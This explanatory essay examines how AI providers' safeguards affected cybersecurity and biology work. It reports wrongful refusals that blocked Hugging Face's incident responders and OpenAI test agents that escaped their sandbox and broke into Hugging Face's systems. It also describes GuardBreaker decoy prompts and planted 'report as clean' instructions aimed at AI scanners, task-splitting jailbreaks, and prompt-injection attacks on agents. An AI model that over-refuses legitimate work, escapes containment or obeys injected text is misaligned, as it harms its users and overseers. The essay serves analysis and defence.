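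Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, still had strong safeguards for both cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations that need more than these safeguards allow to its recently expanded verification programmes. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an independent commentary, calls the rise in biological ability modest and agrees with Anthropic that it falls short of the next risk threshold. Still, 13 of 16 participants in one exercise involving viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

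### Whether more attacks got through

Loosening safeguards is an improvement only if they don't let through correspondingly more harmful requests. For cybersecurity, the best evidence comes from tests of Fable 5.1 that Anthropic published. In one, an automated attacker had 400 calls to the model to complete tasks such as encrypting a victim's files for ransom. The attacker could see when a safeguard blocked it, go back and try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5.

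Outside testers had little success either. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for known flaws and found no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts without getting anything an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan, another testing company, used its own automated attacker to ask 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use.

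These results make a large rise in misses unlikely, at least for the kinds of attack the testers tried, but they can't rule out a small one. The classifiers caught every harmful request in Anthropic's own collection, but a perfect score can't show whether they have become slightly weaker. Criminals may also spend far longer than 74 hours, and nobody publishes a count of those who succeed.

The count of misses also depends on what the policy forbids. In ten of Trajectory's sessions, the testers split an attack into pieces that each looked like defensive or educational work, and Fable 5.1 helped because the rules allowed every piece. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well alone, and does not treat the sessions as failures of its safeguards. That may be right, but the testers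 got Fable 5.1's help by disguising an attack as honest work, which is a form of imitation.

The public evidence for biology is much thinner. When Anthropic announced the 85% cut, it said it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no miss rate. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the cut came entirely from the classifier getting better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, or partly from it catching fewer dangerous ones. Even a small rise in misses would matter, because a single miss could help someone make a biological weapon.

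### What moved the default

The Amazon exploit cannot explain the widest restrictions, which were in place on 9 June, before the government learned of the exploit. Anthropic did expect people to disguise their purposes and attack the classifiers, but its treatment of Claude Opus 5, released that summer, suggests that the model's capability influenced the safeguards more. Opus 5 got looser cybersecurity safeguards and no biology fallback, because Anthropic considered it less dangerous in biology, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. People can lie about their purposes to either model. Attackers may prefer the stronger one, but the simpler explanation for the difference in safeguards is that a harmful request that got past them would do more damage with Fable 5.

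The July classifier is the best candidate for a case in which an exploit widened a default. Amazon's technique resembled imitation because it asked the model to find and fix flaws, as honest programmers do, and the response to it made things harder for those programmers. But the people using the technique were researchers, and nothing in the published record suggests that attackers had become common among people who ask for debugging help. The third link of the chain, a sign that has lost its value, is therefore missing.

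Government pressure best explains why Anthropic responded so strongly to a bypass it considered minor. The company might have fixed it anyway, since it updates its classifiers as it learns of new jailbreaks, but probably less urgently and perhaps with less burden on programmers. The pressure began with the exploit, so their effects can't be fully separated.

The loosening suggests that the broad block on biology came more from haste than from bad actors posing as legitimate users. If impostors had forced the block, it should have lasted until they went away or Anthropic could verify its users' identities. Neither happened for people with everyday questions. Anthropic trained its classifier to make finer distinctions, as it had promised at launch, and restored their access within two months. Imitation better explains the restrictions that remained on virologists and penetration testers, whose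 honest requests can be identical to dangerous ones.

The strictness came mainly from the classifiers around the model, and Anthropic can retrain those classifiers in weeks. In Anthropic's behavioural tests, the underlying model itself, Mythos 5.1, was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify.

By September, Anthropic's policy allowed much of what had alarmed the government in June. Gray Swan's attacker got Fable 5.1 to find flaws in single files of code and, in some scenarios, to write inputs that demonstrated those flaws, all of which the policy permitted.

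## How broad refusals blocked defenders and helped attackers

A wrongful refusal usually wastes a user's time, but it can also help an attacker if the user is trying to stop one. In July 2026, less than two weeks after Fable 5 returned with its stricter classifier, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's security team asked Claude models to help analyse the evidence, but the models refused much of the work.

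### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never planned to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 problems. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, each problem gives a model a known software flaw, and the model must write working attack code for it. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work and relied on an isolated test environment to contain the models.

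The agents got out through flaws in Artifactory, a program that supplied the environment with software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of the company's dataset-processing workers, stole credentials, and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that an AI agent broke in through the company's dataset processing and stole credentials. At the time, the company did not know who was behind the agent or which model powered it. The security team wanted to use a language model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the attacker had done, which credentials it had touched, and which of its actions were decoys. They first tried leading commercial models through the providers' online services.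 The logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to the company, these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, has published the trained parameters for anyone to run or modify. Hugging Face says AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

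Broad refusals blocked security analysts even when no attacker had posed as one. Investigators have to show the model what the attacker wrote, so their requests contain the same dangerous text as an attacker's. A classifier that reacts mainly to that text will make most of its mistakes on requests from people who investigate attacks.

### Which models refused, and for how long

Hugging Face's first disclosure, in July, did not name the models that refused. The company published a longer technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes Hugging Face as saying that Anthropic's Opus and Fable "refused a large part of that work". According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the safeguards treated taking an exploit apart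 the same as launching one. The first disclosure referred to "providers", so another company's models may also have refused, but the later accounts name only Anthropic's.

Anthropic itself classifies this kind of work as benign. Fable 5's fallback to Opus helps little if Opus refuses too, as some version of Opus did here.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, says that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, but does not say by how long. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and by then it had already used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the attack. The failed attempts, the switch and the first analysis must therefore have taken no more than about four days in total, and the delay itself was probably much shorter.

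The refusals probably did little to prolong the attack. According to noze, the agents' last recorded action came on the afternoon of 13 July, after the security team had cut off their network access. A passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) shows that the team recovered some of the logs only while it was stopping the intrusion. Most of the harm would have been to the investigation that followed.

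That investigation still mattered for security, because a company doesn't know which passwords and keys to replace until it knows which ones an intruder has taken. It can replace all of them as a precaution, as Hugging Face began to do, but that takes longer, and the intruder can use the stolen ones until they are replaced. In this case, the agents had split up, encrypted and compressed much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after reconstructing the encryption key.

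The earlier calculation of harm from errors assumed that a refused defender would suffer as much damage as a missed attack would cause. Hugging Face seems to have suffered far less because it had a substitute. But as Cisco Talos points out, Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, and most organisations could not have switched so easily. A small hospital with one security analyst might have had to read the logs by hand.

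### What Hugging Face concluded, and what others did

Hugging Face advised other defenders to test a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it. It added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". People use hosted models through the provider's service, so the provider can check every request.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that defenders in the middle of an incident cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that get their accounts flagged (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Delangue's business depends on open models, and he had opposed restrictions on them before. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform easily. His argument is good for reading logs, which GLM-5.2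 demonstrably could do, but weaker for writing new exploits, because the Hugging Face case provides no evidence of whether GLM-5.2 can do that.

OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models that attacked, so the case also shows what can happen without them. OpenAI says that the classifiers in its commercial products would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym work as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial coding product cut the models' tendency to break into outside systems by more than 99%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in reporting that its products are safer than its experiments. Still, these instructions limit what an agent does without requiring it to refuse a defender who wants a log explained.

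Some American politicians and analysts want to ban Chinese models. Sherman objects in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026) that a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had failed it. That objection assumes that no open-weight model from another country would have been good enough, which nobody appears to have tested on these logs. Still, a ban would have denied a law-abiding company a working substitute, while a criminal could have ignored it.

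### The "safety penalty"

Cisco Talos uses the term "safety penalty" for the friction defenders face when safeguards meant to protect the general public obstruct legitimate security work. If a model won't decode a piece of malware, the analyst has to do it by hand, and during an attack the delay helps the intruder. Talos argues that attackers avoid this penalty because they can choose a model that does not refuse.

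Talos accepts that defenders once gained more from hosted models than they lost through refusals, because hosted models were much better than open-weight models at reasoning and writing code. Talos believes this has changed, because the newest hosted models have tighter safeguards and open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning.

Talos suggests remedies that would give defenders control over the safeguards. A company can buy its own hardware, but the chips may take months to arrive and few security teams have people who can run them. It can rent machines from a provider that adds no refusals of its own, but these are often scarce. It can also keep using a hosted model and automatically send refused requests to a smaller model it controls. Companies in the same industry could pay for a shared model, but they would have to agree on rules for it, and an attack on the whole industry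 could overload it.

The author works for a company that sells security products and whose customers would benefit from fewer refusals. Talos also does not measure the penalty. Its most useful suggestion is that security teams should record how often models refuse them, since the student competition described earlier is still one of the few sources of such figures and used models from 2024. However, a team that records only its own refusals will learn how safeguards hinder its work but almost nothing about the attacks they prevent, because most of those attacks would have hit someone else.

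### Malware written to be refused

Attackers can also cause refusals on purpose. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a malicious script that the security company ESET found in an attack by the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 on a target in Ukraine. The script downloaded and installed a program that the group uses to deliver more malware. It also contained a decoy request about nuclear weapons, addressed to any AI model that might inspect the file.

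The technique, which ESET named GuardBreaker, is meant to work as follows:

1. The attacker puts the decoy in a comment, a part of the script that the computer ignores when it runs.
2. An AI scanner reads the comment before it reaches the malicious code.
3. The scanner's model recognises a forbidden subject and declines to continue.
4. The security software has to decide what to do with a file that nobody has finished checking.

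The trick works if the software treats a refusal as "nothing found" and lets the malware through. If the software instead holds the file for a person to examine, the decoy fails and may even draw attention to the malware, since an honest programmer has little reason to put such a request in a script.

Holding every refused file for review gives attackers another opportunity. Suppose a team can examine 100 files a day, and an attacker submits 1,000 harmless files that contain decoys. The team now has ten days of extra work, and a dangerous file may wait in the same queue. An attacker who can insert a decoy into documents that honest people submit could also make an AI service refuse those people. This denial-of-service attack uses false alarms to make the service unavailable to its legitimate users. WeLiveSecurity similarly warns that attackers could steer AI agents towards actions that require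 human approval and exploit the delay.

ESET describes GuardBreaker as an attempt, and the fact that attackers used it doesn't show that it works. But other attackers besides UAC-0099 apparently expected AI scanners too. WeLiveSecurity reports that the security company Socket found text meant to trigger refusals, along with fake system instructions, in malicious Python packages. In the same campaign, another company, StepSecurity, found a prompt instructing any model that read the file to report it as clean. A different package repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that the model would hit its text limit before reaching the malware.

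The claim about default-deny describes impostors who pretend to be innocent to escape a harsh rule. UAC-0099's decoy instead displayed a sign of danger to trigger one. If a developer responds to impostors by refusing more subjects, the stricter default would give attackers more subjects to use as decoys.

A developer can reduce this weakness without allowing dangerous answers. A model that explains what a malicious script does isn't giving anyone nuclear advice, even if the script contains a request for it. A classifier that reads the answer together with the question, like the one Cunningham and colleagues built, is therefore more likely to let the analysis continue than one that blocks any input containing the forbidden subject. Nobody seems to have published a test of that classifier against GuardBreaker. Such a test should probably include ordinary attack code as well as deliberate decoys,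 because the agents' commands in Hugging Face's logs caused refusals even though there is no sign that the agents planned this.

Refusals can also help defenders find flaws. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026) introduces "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery", in which defenders treat a model's refusal as a possible sign of a flaw. If a model discusses 99 parts of a program and refuses to discuss the hundredth, the refused part may deserve a closer look. The method is less useful if the classifier often blocks harmless code, because most refusals then won't indicate a flaw. An attacker who has a copy of the program can look for the same clues, so the method helps defenders most if they check first.

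### Whether attackers can simply go elsewhere

If every attacker can use an open-weight model, refusals by hosted models burden only honest people. Cisco Talos comes close to this position. It says that attackers don't need jailbreaks, because models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have far fewer restrictions, and people can remove the safety training from an open-weight model that still refuses. It also says that state-sponsored hackers started running their own models after being banned by hosted providers, though it names no group and gives no numbers.

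For some tasks the evidence supports Talos. GLM-5.2 did the log analysis that Claude had refused, so a criminal could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic's tests after the recall of Fable 5 suggested the same about the flaws in Amazon's report. Forlini cites a Business Insider report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

General ability can be a poor guide to hacking ability, however. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes the original ExploitGym results from May 2026:

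| Model | Problems solved, out of 898 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6% |
| Each other combination of model and agent software | Fewer than 15 | Under 2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were among the leading general-purpose models of their time, but both were in the lowest group. A model that matches Opus in everyday work could therefore be far behind the best at writing exploits. At least in May, an attacker who lost access to the top two models would have been considerably less able to write exploits, unless an untested open-weight model could match them.

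These results don't show how good the current substitutes are, because both hosted and open-weight models have improved since the ExploitGym paper appeared. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 after it, in mid-June. The best evidence would come from regularly testing the strongest open-weight models on the same problems, with their safety training removed and with the same time and computing power as the hosted models. The developer of a hosted model could then see which refusals still deny attackers help that they can't get from an open-weight model. SANS, the security training institute, says that the leading commercial models are usually the best available but that their limits sometimes make a local model more sensible. This is a practitioner's judgement, and it applies to attackers as well as defenders.

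The share of attackers who have a substitute will differ from task to task. In the earlier calculation, a refusal policy could remain worthwhile when that share was 90%, but not when it was 99%. The share may well be close to 99% for explaining logs or finding simple flaws, and it is probably lower for turning a difficult flaw into a working exploit. If a developer blocks all of these tasks because they belong to cybersecurity, the block on explaining logs and finding simple flaws harms defenders and provides very little protection.

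### Effort and monitoring

Setting up even an equally good substitute may require buying hardware and learning to run a large model. That work could deter an amateur, and any delay gives defenders time to repair a flaw, but nobody has published a count of how many attackers give up at this point. An attacker with some money could skip most of the work, because the providers that Cisco Talos recommends to defenders rent out machines without adding refusals. The work also deters defenders, who are more likely to be in a hurry because they may not discover that they need a model until an attack begins, while a criminal can prepare one weeks ahead.

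Providers of hosted models can also watch what an account does over time. A single question about a flaw may be harmless, but the provider might notice the same account asking for a way into a company's network the next day, and can then close the account or warn the company. Nobody can do this when a criminal runs an open-weight model at home. A refusal that drives attackers from a hosted model to a private one therefore has a drawback even on security grounds alone, because the provider can no longer see what the attackers are doing.

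Monitoring also has limits. In Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026), the makers of the coding agent OpenCode say that attackers broke into an older system in October and affected 1.4% of the users of its online Console. Some of those users had stored API keys there, which let software use their accounts with AI companies, and developers reported unauthorised charges. To the AI company, a request sent with a stolen key looks like one from an honest customer.

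OpenCode linked the breach to a "large-scale distillation attack" but did not explain how the attack worked, and sceptics said there was no proof the keys were used that way. If OpenCode is right, somebody thought access to hosted models was worth stealing even though open-weight models were freely available, which would be modest evidence that hosted models are still better. It would be weak evidence about what hackers need, though, because people who distil a model want to copy its abilities and so have a particular reason to use the strongest one.

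OpenAI's experience shows that monitoring also depends on how people respond to warnings. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach at Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI connected its models to the breach only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. These were internal tests, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a company monitors its customers. OpenAI has since expanded its automatic checks of models' written reasoning, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

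Stricter monitoring can hurt the same defenders as stricter refusals if it relies on the same signs. An investigator who uploads thousands of attack commands looks suspicious whether the provider reviews a single message or a whole week of activity, and Delangue's complaint was partly about flagged accounts. Hugging Face has since joined OpenAI's trusted access programme for cyber defence, which gives OpenAI a reason to interpret such uploads differently.

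## Replacing claims with verified identity

Hugging Face joined OpenAI's trusted access programme, which gave it an account that an AI company already knew belonged to defenders. Its investigators had lacked such an account in July. Programmes of this kind keep the exception for honest professionals but require evidence of identity that is harder to fake than a claim.

If a provider closes the account of someone who lied about their profession, that person can open another and try a different story. Claiming authorisation may not even help honest users, since it seemed to raise refusals in the student competition. A verified identity is tied to an account that the provider can monitor and revoke. An impostor who loses that account needs another passport or registered company to try again, which makes testing thousands of wordings much harder. Encrypted IFF replies protect friendly aircraft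 in a similar way.

Verifying a person's identity reveals little about what they intend to do. A qualified penetration tester can attack a company that never hired them. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) states that wider access would require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. An identity check mainly establishes who the user is.

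If a miss is 2,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, as in the earlier example, loosening the safeguards for approved accounts in such a programme is worthwhile only while attackers control fewer than about one in 2,000 of them. For a programme with 10,000 accounts, the limit is five. If monitoring catches misuse early enough to prevent half of the harm, the limit doubles to ten. It rises further if approved users lose more from a refusal than ordinary users do, which seems likely for professional network defenders.

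### Three levels of access at OpenAI

OpenAI published an example of what approval changes under its programme, then called Trusted Access for Cyber. A user asks for code that exploits a published flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses. For an approved user who sends the same request, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. If the user then asks to try the exploit on a live website, GPT-5.5 still declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, builds the attack when given the same request.

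The programme is now called Daybreak. OpenAI describes three levels:

| Level | Who can use it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Everyone | Secure code review, patching and general defensive work, with normal safeguards |
| Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for work such as malware analysis and incident response |
| Red | Approved organisations | Specialised cyber models and fewer refusals on the newest general models, for penetration testing and exploit development |

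An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a hardware security key. The key is a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy, so a thief who learns the password still can't sign in. OpenAI also considers the applicant's intended work and may refuse someone who meets every technical requirement. Approved users accept legal terms and monitoring, and in most tools they must switch Daybreak on before it takes effect.

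Red loosens the safeguards on OpenAI's strongest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, but Blue doesn't. Even with Red approval, access to GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, needs a separate decision.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often four combinations of model and access level responded to advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login:

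| Model and access | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference here because it relaxes the checks around the model, while GPT-5.6 Sol itself has learned to refuse these requests. OpenAI had to train a separate model to answer them.

These rates measure willingness, not success. GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym but did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes partly to shorter reports. On a harder exploit-writing test, GPT-5.6 Sol did best within the standard limit on the number of steps. The 95% rate also doesn't measure how many wrongful refusals Red prevents, because OpenAI chose requests it wants most users' models to refuse. One published example asks for a Mac tool that bypasses the system's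 password store and decrypts browser cookies. A thief could use it to take over somebody's accounts, so the safety of answering depends almost entirely on who is asking.

### Anthropic's two programmes

While Fable 5 blocked penetration testers, a free Anthropic programme already loosened the safeguards on the company's Opus and Sonnet models for approved security professionals. Separately, Project Glasswing gave organisations that secure critical software access to Mythos. In October 2026 the company merged the two, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains. The merged programme covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models at three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

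| Level | Who can apply | Work it allows | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None |

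Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team access, Anthropic also asks for proof of the applicant's work, such as a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. An accreditation is better evidence than a job title because another body issued it and Anthropic can check it without relying on the applicant.

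In-house red teams, employees who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, must confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. This requirement addresses authorisation, which an identity check does not establish. The confirmation is still a claim, but the applicant makes it under a verified name and can lose access for lying. Some uses, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, are forbidden at every level.

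Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't loosen the biology safeguards. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for those, which IntuitionLabs reports was invitation-only in early September. Researchers can now apply, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says vetted life scientists can use that model. Anthropic seems not to have published access levels, evidence requirements or waiting times for biologists comparable to those for security teams, so outsiders can't tell how a virologist qualifies.

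### What is known about results

Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some partners. The figures suggest that defenders gain a great deal from a strong model with few safeguards, but they don't show whether the vetting kept attackers out. Finding vulnerabilities is also only part of reducing cyber risk, and in October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced that risk enough.

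Neither company appears to have published how many applicants its current cybersecurity programme has approved or rejected. The closest figure is for Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model. Anthropic had opened it to more than 200 companies and governments by June, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

Most evidence about waiting times consists of targets and anecdotes. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that its researcher hit a block on Claude one morning and had approval that afternoon. Red Team applicants now wait more than two weeks because of high demand. Even the two-day target for Defense access could be too slow for a team under attack, so a company should apply before it needs access.

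Approved users can still be refused. Anthropic tells them to expect some blocks on work their level allows, and OpenAI says both its outer checks and its models may still refuse. Neither company seems to have published how often this happens, so it is impossible to say how much of the original problem remains for a verified analyst.

There is also no public count of approved accounts that have been stolen or misused. OpenAI has disclosed one failure, a technical fault in its verification process. The company removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected and asked their owners to reapply. It apologised for the disruption but did not say how many people lost access or whether the fault had led it to approve anyone it should have rejected.

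### Who gets left out

Independent penetration testers can't apply to either company for the access their job requires, because both reserve it for organisations. A testing firm without an outside credential can join Anthropic's Red Team level only if it has been registered for at least a year and has two certified testers, so a new one-person business wouldn't qualify. Universities can apply to Anthropic as organisations, but a student who wants to practise attacks would need their university to apply and to meet standards written for professional teams.

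Foreign researchers can be denied access because of where they work, however trustworthy they are, and better evidence can't change that. Daybreak isn't available in every region. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that the company considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. That risk is real, since a government could order an honest laboratory to hand over its account.

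Both companies have tried to widen access by other means. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services, and OpenAI has offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to defend civilian infrastructure. Anthropic scans open-source projects for free. It also lets approved firms apply to do security work for customers, who receive the finished results without using the model themselves. A small hospital that can afford such a firm could benefit without proving anything about its own staff. These services help less with education or independent research, where people need to work with the model directly.

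### Privacy and stolen accounts

LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without the usual filters. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data, for 30 days in the case of Mythos models, to look for misuse. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the data on infrastructure they control. Until then, an investigator who uploads a stolen password found in a log may have to leave a copy with another company.

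The objection is stronger when the user shouldn't have needed verification at all. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude to look for security problems in their own product. Claude found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to supplying an ID, waiting days and accepting data retention for permission that might not be granted, and used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 instead. Anthropic says people don't need the verification programme for everyday secure development. If the engineer's account is accurate, the block was probably a false alarm, and the remedy was a better classifier.

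Verification also gives criminals a new target, because an approved account is worth more than an ordinary one. Hardware keys make it harder to steal a sign-in. To limit the damage from leaked API keys, Anthropic makes those at the Defense level expire within seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting API keys at that level. In 2025, Anthropic was already paying outside companies to watch black markets for leaked credentials. None of these measures reliably stops a dishonest employee or an intruder who controls a computer where an approved analyst is signed in.

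Criminals may also use someone else's good reputation to avoid suspicion. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who concealed their location and purpose, and requests that reached Claude through a platform serving many life scientists.

Stronger account security can lock out the people it protects, as Mark XII's changing codes did. An individual Daybreak user who loses every way of signing in must use a saved recovery key and then wait 48 hours. During an attack, two days without the model could be worse than the risk of a stolen password. A spare hardware key avoids most of this problem, but the user has to register it beforehand.

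### Companies as gatekeepers

OpenAI and Anthropic now help decide which security companies can use the best tools, and Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Approval also has commercial value. Lagonsin (2026) covered one security company's approval as news in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*. A rejected competitor has little recourse. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed. Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days, but it alone decides whether to withdraw access from someone it believes has broken its rules.

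The exception can't exist unless someone makes these decisions, and a company that will be blamed for misuse has good reason to make them carefully. Outside credentials reduce the company's discretion, since a testing body decides who earns an accreditation. For Specialized access, Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government. This involves a public authority, but it also gives the government a say over which foreign power companies can test their own defences with the model. An independent appeal or published approval rates by country and size of organisation would each answer the complaint better.

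Exceptions may also help keep a broad default in place. Once large companies and governments have their own access, the people still facing refusals are mostly those with the least influence over the developer. Anthropic's treatment of malware analysis shows some sign of this. In July the company classed the work as benign, but by October it was warning users of its general models that classifiers might interrupt it, and inviting professionals whose work was blocked to apply for verification. Verification gives defenders a quick way around a classifier's mistakes, but they now bear the burden of proof.

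However, Anthropic loosened its safeguards for everyone in August and September, when both Glasswing and the earlier verification programme already existed, so exceptions for some users didn't stop the company from improving the default for the rest. The merged programme is only two months old, so it is too early to tell whether that will continue. If Anthropic and OpenAI regularly published wrongful-refusal rates for users without approval, outsiders could see whether the default was still improving.

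## Permission rules for AI agents facing hostile content

A verified account shows a provider who is using a model, but not whose instructions the model is following. If an approved security analyst's agent opens a stranger's email that contains a prompt injection, the agent may carry out the stranger's instructions using the analyst's passwords and files. Vetting the analyst more carefully wouldn't help, because the analyst has done nothing wrong, so developers also restrict what agents can do.

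Default-deny is easier to defend for actions than for answers. An agent acts through tools, and its owner can list the tools, folders and websites a job requires, whereas nobody can list every acceptable answer to a question about malware. Ordinary software outside the model can then enforce the list without judging anyone's intentions, so even persuasive text from an attacker can't give the agent access to a folder that isn't on the list.

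An agent can also usually ask its user to settle a doubtful case, because the attacker is usually a third party and the user knows whether they wanted to send a particular email. If a chatbot asks a user about their purpose, the answer may come from the attacker. When an agent raises a false alarm, the result is a short delay rather than a lost answer, so the owner can reasonably block more. This assumes that the user reads the question before approving.

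### One inbox under three rules

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises developers to give an agent no more than two of three powers in any one session:

1. The agent can read material from sources it has no reason to trust.
2. The agent can reach private data or sensitive systems.
3. The agent can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. Somebody should approve its actions, or the developer should find another reliable check.

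Meta's example is an assistant that reads and answers email. Suppose such an agent handles a small shop's email overnight. Regular contacts send 60 messages and strangers send 40. Of the strangers, 30 ask about prices, which are public, and 10 ask about an order, so the agent must open the shop's records to answer them. An attacker sends one more message telling the agent to forward the shop's invoices to an outside address, and the agent obeys as far as the rules allow.

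| Rule | The 40 honest strangers | The attacker's message |
|---|---|---|
| Default-allow: send to any address that isn't on a blocklist | All get an answer at once | The invoices go out, because the attacker's address is new |
| Default-deny: send only to known contacts, and ask the owner about anyone else | All wait for the owner | The owner sees a request to send invoices to an unknown address |
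| Limited combination: after reading a stranger's message, open the shop's records only if the owner approves | Thirty get an answer at once and ten wait | The owner sees a request to open the invoices |

The third rule denies by default only when all three powers are combined. It stops the theft with 11 requests to the owner instead of 41. An attacker can still get the agent to send strangers foolish or fraudulent replies in the shop's name. Meta says its rule addresses the worst consequences of prompt injection and does not replace other precautions.

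Both stricter rules rely on an exception for a list of known contacts. If a criminal takes over a supplier's mailbox, his message arrives as trusted mail. He can then ask the agent to send the invoices to the supplier's address, which is on the list and whose mail he can now read.

### How a stranger's text passes for the user's

An agent is supposed to do what its user asks and treat everything else it reads as information. But a language model receives both as text and has no reliable way to tell them apart. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this weakness, with 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and chat systems. It combines these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. The main attack was a note written to look as if it came from the user. It succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases when it named the user and the model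 correctly, but in only 23.2% when it named the wrong user.

Designers can't remove the exception for user instructions, because an agent that ignores its user is useless. But they can make those instructions harder to fake by basing trust on where text came from rather than on claims in the text itself.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and an attacker has planted a different account number in a transaction record that the agent reads. The agent has permission to make payments, and paying a bill is an approved purpose, so checks on permission and purpose alone would miss the wrong recipient. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes AgentCap, a system that also checks where the recipient came from. It allows the payment if the recipient appears in the user's request or another trusted source, and blocks it if the recipient appears only in material from outsiders.

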